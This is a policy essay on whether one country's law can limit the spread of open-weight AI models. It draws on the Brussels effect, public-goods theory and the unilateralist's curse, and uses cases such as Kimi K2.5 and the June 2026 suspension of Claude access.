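# Whether Open-Weight AI Models Would Spread Despite a Restrictive National Law

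## Open weights, national laws and four meanings of "spread"

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Some officials and researchers want to restrict the most capable of these models, largely because users can remove the safeguards against hacking or weapons-making. Others value them because they compete with the few companies that sell access to the strongest systems, and because businesses can adapt them and run them on their own machines. A restriction would come from a national government, but the file can easily be sent across borders. Whether one country's law can limit the spread of these models while other countries permit them is therefore a separate question from whether the limit would be wise.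 The question became pressing in the United States in 2026. By then, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

### Weights and services

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers. The weights then stay fixed and determine how the model responds to any input. Training is expensive, but copying the result costs no more than copying any other file of that size. Mistral-7B, a small model with seven billion weights, takes up 4.4 gigabytes in a compressed version that Bin Adil and Aamir examined in *modelDNA* (2026), about as much as a high-definition film.

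Open-weight models are less open than open-source software, which comes with the code others need to rebuild it. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data or part of the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A recipient can run such a model and train it further, but could not recreate it from scratch.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient that begins with models nobody outside the developer can use. Models usually called closed are a little further along the gradient. Outsiders can use them, but only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. The company running the service processes each request on its own computers and sends back the answer, so it can refuse requests or stop providing the service.

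In June 2026 the US government sent a letter directing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer. It could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. One letter to one company had therefore ended access worldwide. The government later changed its mind, which allowed Anthropic to restore access, and on 1 July Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the models were back.

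A developer cannot cut off people who have already downloaded a model's weights, because they can run the model on their own computers without sending anything back to the developer. Deleting the original listing removes only one copy. The developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce and cite reports that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. OpenAI made a similar point to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, which quotes the company in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report on open models. OpenAI had cut off state-affiliated hackers who were using its closed models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

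Released weights cannot be recalled, but access to them through a particular service can be cut off. Many people who use an open-weight model never hold the weights. They rent time on a copy that a cloud company runs, and a government can order that company to stop, just as Washington ordered Anthropic.

### One model from training to use

Kimi K2.5 shows that a model can pass through many organizations and come under many governments. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained it, so the Chinese government had authority over the training. Other governments could intervene only through what Moonshot needed to buy. The United States had done so since October 2022 by controlling exports of the most powerful training chips, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount.

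Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists downloadable weights, a permissive licence (a modified MIT licence) and no training code. The weights are on Hugging Face, the main hosting platform for such files, and Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* page there gives the model's size as 1.1 trillion parameters. The Chinese government could have forbidden the upload. Because Hugging Face is an American company, the US government could order it to remove the weights, but could not stop Moonshot from posting them on a Chinese site.

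Other companies then ran the model for customers. The American chipmaker NVIDIA offers it through a trial service and lists the deployment geography as "Global". So does Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for a fee. Both firms are subject to American law, wherever their customers are.

Anyone who would rather have the file can download it, and the government where that person lives has authority over the download. In practice, a model's size limits who can run it. A trillion weights at half a byte each take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Enthusiasts have found ways around this. For example, mlx-community's *Kimi-K2.5* is a copy converted for Apple computers, with instructions for running it as a local server. Still, a model this large mostly suits organisations with powerful hardware, which a regulator can find more easily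 than someone running Mistral-7B at home.

A model can also spread through derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with others. Sharing a design or some code is not enough. Kimi K2.5 had a prominent American derivative within weeks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor compared possible base models for its coding assistant, chose K2.5, trained it further on a large body of code, and then improved it by trial and reward on programming tasks. Cursor's launch material did not mention Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the company confirmed the connection after users noticed traces of Kimi, and added that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final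 model had gone into the base. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that it had accessed the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

If users had not noticed that Composer 2 had a Chinese parent, an American regulator might have struggled to find out. Bin Adil and Aamir report 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 and cite an earlier finding that more than 60% document no parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found family trees many generations long. Bin Adil and Aamir's software looks for a model's parent by comparing small samples of two models' weights, and it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in their test. But the software needs access to the weights, which outsiders don't have when a company offers its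 derivative only as a service.

Cursor's customers, at the end of the chain, are programmers in many countries, each under their own government. In this one case, American companies hosted the Chinese model and built its best-known derivative. Whether that gives the US government much control depends on how easily companies elsewhere could replace them.

### Release rules and use rules

A release rule limits the publication or export of model weights by developers under a country's authority. A use rule limits importing, hosting or using a model inside the country, wherever the model comes from.

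Suppose Arland forbids its developers to publish the weights of any model above a certain size. Borland has no such law, and a company there publishes Heron, a model well above Arland's limit, on a site in a third country. A student in Arland downloads it. Nobody has broken Arland's law, because it does not apply to the Borland company, the student published nothing, and Arland's own developers have not released their weights. If the law was meant to keep such models out of circulation, it has failed in this case.

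Now Arland adds a rule that nobody in the country may host Heron, run it commercially or build products on it. The Borland company is still beyond Arland's reach, and the student may well keep the copy. An Arland insurer that handles claims with Heron will probably stop, because it has auditors, a registered address, a contract with a cloud provider and money that a regulator can take in fines. Stopping a local software firm that has retrained Heron and sells the result as Wren is harder, because the rule must cover derivatives and the regulator must be able to find out where Wren came from.

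Some laws combine the two kinds. The European Union's, for example, attaches duties to placing a model on the European market, wherever its developer is based. But a government that starts with only a release rule will face pressure to go further. NTIA reasoned in 2024 that if one state prohibits open weights and others do not, the restrictive state must keep its citizens from getting models published elsewhere, which means restricting websites. The agency saw a risk that this would split the internet along national lines.

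### What it means for a model to spread

People who argue about whether a law would "stop the spread" of open-weight models often have different things in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- Existence: the weights are public somewhere in the world.
- Access: people in the restricting country can get the weights, or can reach a copy that someone else runs.
- Business use: firms in that country run the model openly, in their products and daily work.
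- Renewal: new versions keep appearing.

Existence does not vary by country, and one willing developer anywhere can bring it about by publishing a model's weights. A launch is easy to confuse with publication. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot unveiled a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November. Between those dates, outside testers had already scored the model, but there was no public file to copy.

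A model can exist but be of little use in a given country, because the authorities block the sites that carry it or because the people who want it lack the chips, software and engineers to run it. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees this dependence on other resources as the basis for a business strategy of giving the weights away and selling the stack of products around them.

If firms obey a law restricting use and individuals ignore it, the likely result is access without business use. Business use can be very large and still leave few records. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. One of its examples is Airbnb. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese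 AI* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Airbnb has no contract with a Chinese developer and has paid none of them, so records of payments to China would not reveal this use, even though Airbnb and the servers are entirely within reach of American law.

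Renewal depends on future releases, so the fact that published weights cannot be recalled helps less here. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and its successor, K3, in July, then announced K3.1 Pro three months later. A user left with K2.5 would still have a working model, but it would fall further behind with each release. New versions depend on developers who can afford to train them and whose governments let them publish. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial part in the rise of the country's open models, and they see no guarantee that the support will continue.

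So the same law can fail to stop one kind of spread and succeed in stopping another, and which kind matters depends on what the government wanted. If it fears that a model could help someone make a pathogen, most of the problem is that the model exists anywhere. If it wants to keep its banks and hospitals from depending on a foreign supplier, the law could succeed even if the model remained easy to download.

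### The short case on each side

The number of possible publishers supports the view that a unilateral law merely moves publication abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, and there are others in France and the United States. A law that stops some of them leaves the rest, and one publisher is enough to make open weights available. The AI reporter Tony Peng writes that "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes". He expects an American ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad download the file. Hedlin argues that if American developers stopped releasing open models, Chinese models would spread further in other countries, and the United States would lose the chance to distribute better safeguards through its own releases. Heavy-handed control of closed models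 may also drive customers towards open ones. After the June shutdown, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, the defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

The Peng quotation comes from *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), which argues against his view. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban but wants the government to be able to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. He replies to Peng that people have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or from the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He expects outlawed models to move to places like the dark web, where ordinary companies would have little interest in them. Khawam likewise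 thinks export controls can still work after weights are published, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

On this view, even if the model file still exists, a law can change who uses it, how soon and at what cost. Firms that already depend on a model may need months to replace it. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, IANS reported. A law in a big enough market might also influence what foreign developers publish, which scholars call the Brussels effect.

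MacCarthy's comparison with gun bans does little to support his argument, since someone has to make and deliver a new gun for each new owner. Copyright infringement, which he also mentions, is a closer comparison because it too involves files that cost almost nothing to copy. He concedes that the real enforcement problem is facilities, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction. His remedy is cooperation with China, which goes beyond a unilateral law.

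MacCarthy and Peng are to some extent talking about different people. Peng is thinking of an attacker abroad and MacCarthy of ordinary American companies with something to lose, and each may be right about that group. That leaves the small firm or lone programmer inside the restricting country, who breaks no law today and would have to decide whether a forbidden model was worth the trouble of using a foreign server. MacCarthy doesn't estimate how many would do so.

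## When one market's rules change what is sold everywhere

A country's law can change what foreign companies make even if no other government adopts it. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a Brussels consultant to update manufacturers on new European Union legislation. The Japanese government did not help write those rules, but companies had to follow them to sell to European customers.

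The Brussels effect occurs when one market's rules change what companies sell everywhere. If it extended to open-weight models, the Borland company in the earlier example might test Heron more thoroughly to satisfy Arland, or hold it back, even though Borland's law required neither.

### Bradford's five conditions

The term "Brussels effect" comes from Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School. Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU was setting standards for much of the world without needing treaties or other nations' cooperation. The idea extends the California effect, in which manufacturers sometimes apply California's strict standards to everything they make because the state is a large market. In a shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford stresses that foreign firms often dislike the European rule but adapt because losing European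 customers would cost them more.

In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about her 2020 book on the subject, Bradford describes five conditions that must all hold for one market's rules to change what is sold everywhere.

Market size is the first factor, because a firm that ignores a market's rules loses sales there. The pressure to comply therefore depends on how much the firm sells in that market. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers had a strong presence there and adapted.

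A government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and fine or exclude firms that break them. The European Commission has imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel. Bradford thought the fast-growing Asian economies would take time to build such institutions.

A market's rules change what is sold elsewhere only if they are stricter than the rules there, since a firm that meets the strictest standard will usually meet the others too. One of Bradford's examples is the soft plastic toy that disappeared from McDonald's children's meals in the US because of EU rules. Until the 1980s, European firms adjusted to stricter American standards instead.

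The rules must also apply to inelastic targets, which cannot easily move out of reach. Europeans will not emigrate to buy different food, so a food company must meet the European standard or give them up as customers. By contrast, a shipping company can register its ships in another country, and a tax on financial transactions can drive trading abroad.

These four conditions only ensure that firms comply in Europe. Whether they also comply elsewhere depends on non-divisibility, the condition that Bradford says matters most to the analysis. A product is non-divisible if making separate versions for different markets is impossible or costs more than it saves. After the EU tightened its chemicals rules, Dow Chemical announced that all its production would conform, wherever it was sold, and Estée Lauder applied a single safety standard to 95% of its output. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When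 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Film distributors, by contrast, could divide their market with DVD region codes, and employers can offer long holidays in France and short ones in Texas.

### From company practice to law

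Bradford distinguishes this de facto effect, which works through companies' choices, from a de jure effect, in which other governments enact similar rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one. An exporter that has paid to meet a European standard competes at home with firms that have not, so it has a reason to lobby for a domestic law that would impose the same costs on them.

The lobbying has been less common than one might expect from the theory. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as common for American and Californian rules but found it demonstrated for only one EU measure, an environmental management scheme for companies. Governments also copy EU rules for other reasons. Bradford points out that the rules are detailed and available in many languages, so a country with few specialists of its own can easily borrow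 them.

### A forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Their paper was a forecast, written two years before the EU adopted the law.

A company that has decided to stay in the European market can either sell the compliant version of its product everywhere or keep two versions. Selling the compliant version everywhere means paying the running costs of compliance for customers whose governments don't require it, and perhaps offering them a slower or less capable product. Keeping two versions means developing and documenting both and working out which customer should get which. The company will choose whichever option is more profitable.

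The case for selling one version worldwide is stronger the earlier in development the two versions would have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this point the fork. Tesla could fork late when European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018. It reduced Autopilot's functions there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A requirement to use more representative training data forces an early fork, because the developer may have to collect new data and train a second model.

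Their conclusions differed by type of system:

| System or rule | Forecast of a de facto effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Likely | Makers sell one product worldwide, and a change can mean repeating expensive studies |
| Hiring and worker-management software | Possible | International platforms favour a single version, but employers' needs vary by region |
| Credit scoring | Unlikely | National or regional companies do most of it, under local rules |
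| Government uses such as policing | Unlikely | These markets are already regional |
| Notices that a user is talking to a chatbot | Weak | A company can show the notice to Europeans only |
| Prohibited uses | Unlikely | The rule removes a product from Europe and leaves it on sale elsewhere |
| Foundation models | Possible | It depends on how early the fork comes |

A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products, and the open-weight models that worry governments are foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a developer might make one comply with European rules because the law demanded it, because business customers required it in contracts, or because compliance would improve the developer's reputation. Making separate versions would be expensive if compliance required changes to the original training, but cheap if developers could comply by training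 the finished model a little further or filtering its answers. Siegmann and Anderljung left the question of which changes would be needed to future research. Developers could also avoid the strictest duties by forbidding certain uses, as OpenAI already did when it barred GPT-3 customers from using the model to decide who gets credit or a job.

ChatGPT appeared three months after the forecast. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, writes that its release prompted EU legislators to add a separate category for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the largest. European law therefore now covers foundation models directly, a question still under negotiation in 2022. But the politics became less favourable. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement on AI that China and every EU member supported, and the Commission later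 considered pausing the Act's implementation.

There is still little evidence that companies apply the EU AI Act to products outside Europe. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But an American company with European customers has to deal with the Act anyway, and a mention in a disclosure does not show whether its customers outside Europe get the European version. According to the same article, some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

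### Is data protection a good guide?

Much of the optimism about the AI Act comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for an equivalent for AI. Bradford argues that European privacy rules spread largely because companies like Google found it technically hard to separate European data from the rest, and so adjusted their operations worldwide.

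Scholars disagree about how much of the GDPR's influence came from companies changing their practices worldwide. Crum considers such changes at firms like Apple and Google more important than the foreign laws modelled on the GDPR. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, attributes the regulation's best-known influence to legislatures that adopted large parts of its text, which he distinguishes from Bradford's market mechanism. If Greenleaf is right, the GDPR, the most famous case of the Brussels effect, is weak evidence that companies will voluntarily apply a European AI rule abroad.

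Crum notes that governments copying the GDPR also wanted to keep data flowing to and from the EU. There is no obvious equivalent incentive for restricting open-weight models, because a country that declines to copy a neighbour's restriction loses no similar access unless the neighbour adds a penalty.

Crum also objects that the AI market is structured differently from the one in which the GDPR took hold. The GDPR applies very broadly, but in practice it depended heavily on compliance by a few huge platforms, whose services benefit from large networks of users. AI applications have weaker network effects, and customers can often replace one model with another. Providers can also tailor applications to different countries, as many smartphone apps already are. Crum therefore expects something closer to experimentalist governance, a theory in which regulators facing the same uncertain problem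 try different measures, watch one another's results and copy selectively. He finds signs of this in the Act, which leaves many technical standards for later and involves AI companies in drafting codes of practice. Crum describes the two theories as points on a spectrum, and his assessment, like the 2022 forecast, is a prediction.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, are more optimistic about the Act's reach for general-purpose models. Few companies can afford to build such models, and most others build products from them. A small firm that depends on another company's model cannot easily produce a European version of it, and even a large developer may find a second version too expensive. This fits much of what Crum says about applications, since a car's voice assistant can vary by country while the underlying model stays the same.

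Open weights weaken Almada and Radu's argument, though. A firm that has the weights can make its own version, as Cursor did when it retrained Kimi K2.5 for programming. A European company could add whatever European law required, and a company elsewhere could remove it. The original developer has less reason to build one compliant model for everyone if users can adapt the model themselves.

Almada and Radu mainly worry that the Act could spread and still do harm. It treats AI largely as a product safety issue, where risk means the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. They doubt that this approach can capture damage to fundamental rights, such as many small intrusions that add up. Companies and governments might adopt the European method and assume that it had dealt with rights as well. Almada and Radu accept that other legislatures could add their own protections, and they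 think this side effect is more likely to come through companies than through copied laws.

Almada expected the Act to have less influence than the GDPR (*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, 2025). Many countries lack the experts to apply such a law, some want rules of their own, and companies that dislike European requirements may lobby against copying them. ITIF, an American think tank, goes further in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) and calls the whole process coercion. Bradford had already answered the charge of "regulatory imperialism" in 2014, arguing that the EU was mainly trying to build its own single market and that its influence abroad was largely a by-product. The EU's motive probably matters less to the spread of a rule than other governments' resistance, because a government that feels coerced is unlikely to copy the law.

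### Market access when the product is free

Bradford's theory assumes that a seller has revenue to lose, but a developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from downloads. It could still lose related income in a large market, such as subscriptions to its own hosted service, fees from partners like Fireworks AI, or sales of cloud computing. Developers differ greatly in how much of this income they have and where it comes from. One with many paying customers in the restricting country resembles the Korean carmakers in Europe. Another may earn its money at home and publish abroad mainly for reputation, making it more like the American carmakers that sold almost nothing in Europe.

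A regulator can enforce its rules more easily against some companies than others. A fine set as a percentage of turnover is a serious threat to a company with local offices and bank accounts, but much less of a threat to one that has neither and can keep publishing from abroad. Pressure on hosting platforms and business users inside the country would not stop that company from publishing.

Strict rules don't always spread to other markets. Bradford observed in 2021 that technology companies had not adopted China's stricter rules on online speech worldwide, because they preferred to be associated with European values. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Beijing effect" was possible through Chinese firms' exports, and open weights could plausibly produce one. If a Chinese developer trains a model to satisfy its own government and then publishes it, foreign users get the results of that training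 whether or not their own governments want them. In that case, a government's influence comes from its authority over the developer, however small its share of the world's users.

The condition of inelastic targets applies differently to companies and individuals. Almada and Radu point out that the AI Act can apply to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, so a bank in Frankfurt does not escape the law by moving a server abroad. Individuals are as unlikely to emigrate as the food shoppers in Bradford's example, but they can avoid the law without leaving. Siegmann and Anderljung note that if a rule left out imports, buyers could switch to them at practically no cost. A rule that does cover imported models has much the same weakness if people can download them at home unnoticed.

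The remaining condition, non-divisibility, may not favour the restricting country, even though nobody can reliably keep a public file out of one region. A developer can refuse downloads from that region's internet addresses or offer a licence that excludes its residents, but someone elsewhere can still copy the file and pass it on. Google had to solve its similar difficulty with European data to stay within the law, whereas a developer whose file leaks across a border may face no consequences. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that a good-faith check of customers' locations would usually satisfy European regulators. If the same standard applied to downloads, a developer could meet it by blocking one region and still publish everywhere else.

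A stricter law could hold a model's developer responsible for every copy that reached the country. A developer with a large business there would then have to make the published model comply, withhold it from everyone, or give up the business. The law would change little for a developer with no business there.

### Rules that shape a model and rules against publishing it

Every exact copy of a model keeps the effects of its developer's training choices, such as leaving out data on dangerous viruses or teaching the model to refuse certain requests. But recipients can remove the refusals by training their copy further. Restoring the missing knowledge probably takes more work, since someone has to find the data and pay for the additional training. Filters that check a model's answers, limits on who can open an account and staff who watch for abuse are part of the service rather than the weights,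 so someone who runs the model at home does not get them.

Rules on testing, documentation and training data have the best chance of spreading through open weights, because the developer does most of this work once, before release, and it costs the same however many people download the model. Siegmann and Anderljung considered a de facto effect most likely for requirements that have low running costs and for those that force a company to split its product into separate versions early in development. Duties to monitor a product after its sale are poorly suited to open weights, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. Documentation is easy to publish with a model but is also easily lost, and many models on Hugging Face have no record of the model they were derived from.

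A foreign developer may have less reason to follow a publication ban worldwide than a testing rule. Suppose the Borland company expects to earn $10 million a year by selling a hosted version of Heron in Arland. If Arland requires safety tests that cost $2 million, the company will probably run them, and any resulting improvements will reach everyone who downloads the model. Now suppose Arland instead forbids publishing the weights of any model as large as Heron. The company could comply worldwide by keeping Heron private, but it would lose the benefits of publication in every other country. It would gain nothing in return if it could keep its Arland customers by blocking downloads there.

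Siegmann and Anderljung similarly thought the AI Act's prohibitions were unlikely to have a de facto effect. Almada and Radu agree, because a company can keep selling a banned system wherever it remains legal. The de jure route is weaker too. In Bradford's account, exporters lobby for matching laws at home after they have paid to comply with the foreign ones. If no Borland company complies with Arland's ban, none has that reason to lobby for a similar ban in Borland.

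Arland could make its ban more costly to ignore by closing its market to any company that publishes such weights anywhere. The EU has attached similar conditions to market access. Its emissions trading scheme required airlines to hold permits for an entire flight that landed in Europe, even though only about 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in EU airspace. An airline that refused faced a fine or even a ban from European airports. If Arland set such a condition, the Borland company would have $10 million a year at stake. It would stop publishing if publication was worth less to it than that, and leave Arland otherwise.

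Some proposals combine both kinds of rule. Under MacCarthy's, for example, a ban would follow only if a model failed a safety assessment. A foreign developer with American business to protect has a reason to take part if it expects to pass. A developer that expects to fail is in the same position as a company facing a ban, and its model is the kind the government most wants to stop.

The European Commission's decision to block General Electric's merger with Honeywell is probably the best precedent for a prohibition with worldwide effect. A merger, like the publication of a file, cannot take place in some countries and not in others, and the Commission can block one between foreign companies if they have enough turnover in the EU. But stopping that merger only required two companies to abandon it, whereas keeping a certain level of AI capability out of public hands would require every developer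 able to reach that level to refrain from releasing it.

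## Why the most permissive producer can decide what exists

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Clean air is the usual example. If publishing an AI model would be dangerous, the absence of that model is a public good for the whole world, but a single publisher can end it by releasing the model.

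### The weakest link

Most economists had assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest amount that any member provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest amount, as when several people pursue a prize that would benefit everyone. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city's defences. A single wall protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch, but a city with several walls is as well protected as its highest wall allows.

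The existence of an open-weight model is a best-shot good, because one developer can supply it to the world by uploading the weights. Its absence is a weakest-link good, because every developer able to make the model must refrain from publishing it.

Hirshleifer expected smaller shortfalls in weakest-link goods than in best-shot ones. When contributions add up, people are tempted to free-ride, or leave the work to others. Someone responsible for a link in a chain is less tempted, since the whole chain will fail if theirs does. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported this prediction.

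But this hope depends on everyone valuing the good enough to contribute their share. In Varian's analysis, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the result, and larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome. A developer that doesn't publish gives up publicity, users and perhaps income, so one that values these highly and worries little about the danger will publish, however careful the others are.

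The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), calls disease eradication a clear weakest-link case, because one country's failure ruins the whole effort. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, but the campaign still nearly failed. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, since it could then stop vaccinating. By contrast, the last developer willing to publish a model has an incentive to go ahead, because everyone else's restraint leaves it without competition.

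Barrett later put nuclear non-proliferation in a separate category, "mutual restraint", for goods that countries provide by not doing something (AI Impacts, 2016). Not releasing model weights fits that category well.

People disagree about whether non-release is a good. Barrett also described bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) objects that the concept is useful for outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. The absence of a powerful open model doesn't meet that test, because a government that expects the model to help its businesses will see no reason to prevent its release.

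### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, one might publish a dangerous model by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each member acts if they estimate that its value is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, most members may realise this, but the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will be optimistic enough to act. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and they became a major pest.

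If each of *N* people has the same chance *p* of wrongly judging the action to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one of the paper's examples, nobody is selfish or biased towards acting. The action's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly take the action about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

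To remedy this, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members could share their information, vote, or act only if their estimate is well above zero. They also suggest deferring to the law, but warn that where no international law applies, "deference to national laws would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations". The country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. In the earlier example, Arland's ban prevents mistakes by its own developers, but developers in Borland can still make them.

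Conversely, if an action requires everyone's participation, one party that underestimates its value can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. One government could undermine a worldwide agreement against publishing certain models in this way, by staying out and letting its developers publish.

One objection is that much progress has come from people whose peers would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. An online reply makes a stronger claim in its title, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. The objection matters for open models because many of them are useful. If a model would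 do more good than harm, several independent publishers make it less likely that excessive caution will keep it from the public.

### Which country acts

The same reasoning works when developers differ in how likely they are to publish. Suppose developers in Arland, Borland and a third country, Corland, could each publish a model of a certain ability next year. The chance that they do is 0.5 in Arland, 0.8 in Borland and 0.1 in Corland, and the decisions are independent. The model stays unpublished only if all three countries' developers refrain, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 0.91. For any number of countries, it is

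*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

A perfectly effective ban reduces one country's chance to zero:

| Countries with a ban | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Corland | 0.90 |
| Arland | 0.82 |
| Arland and Corland | 0.80 |
| Borland | 0.55 |

A ban in Borland alone is far more likely to prevent publication than bans in both Arland and Corland. One country's ban prevents publication only when its developers would have been the only ones to publish. The chance of that is 0.09 for Arland and 0.36 for Borland.

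Publication can be likely in a country even if each of its developers is cautious. If twelve developers in Borland each had an independent 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish would be 93%. The dozen or more Chinese publishers that Meinhardt and colleagues counted surely don't decide independently, since they share a government, but there are enough of them that China is probably closer to Borland's position than to Corland's.

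### How long a ban delays publication

A ban may delay a model's release even if it can't prevent it. Suppose that without a ban, Arland's developers would publish a model in January and Borland's would publish an equally capable one *L* months later. Arland's ban then delays the release of such a model by *L* months. If Arland's developers had planned to wait until March, the delay is two months shorter, and if Borland's were going to publish first, there is no delay. A release ban can therefore gain at most about *L* months, as long as it doesn't also slow Borland's developers.

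In some cases *L* may already be close to zero. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on hard-to-find biological knowledge before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would not have kept that level of ability from the public.

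Whether a delay helps depends on what people do with the time. Suppose *L* is six months and the model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. If hospitals can use a closed version to find and fix the flaws in four months, Arland's ban protects them completely. If the work takes two years, the ban shortens the dangerous period from 24 months to 18. If hospitals don't start until the open model appears, the ban only postpones the danger by six months.

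Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a well-funded attacker denied an open model may steal the weights of a closed one, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. Someone defending a small organisation may have none of these options. In Commey's baseline example, which uses assumed numbers, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After two years without a release, an attacker would have an 85% chance of having found a substitute, compared with 75% for a defender. Publication would therefore make more difference to defenders than to these attackers.

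However, a ban could delay amateur attackers more than anyone, because many have no other way to get a comparable model. Commey does not conclude that publication is better, because that depends on how much damage the amateurs would do and how well defenders would use the model.

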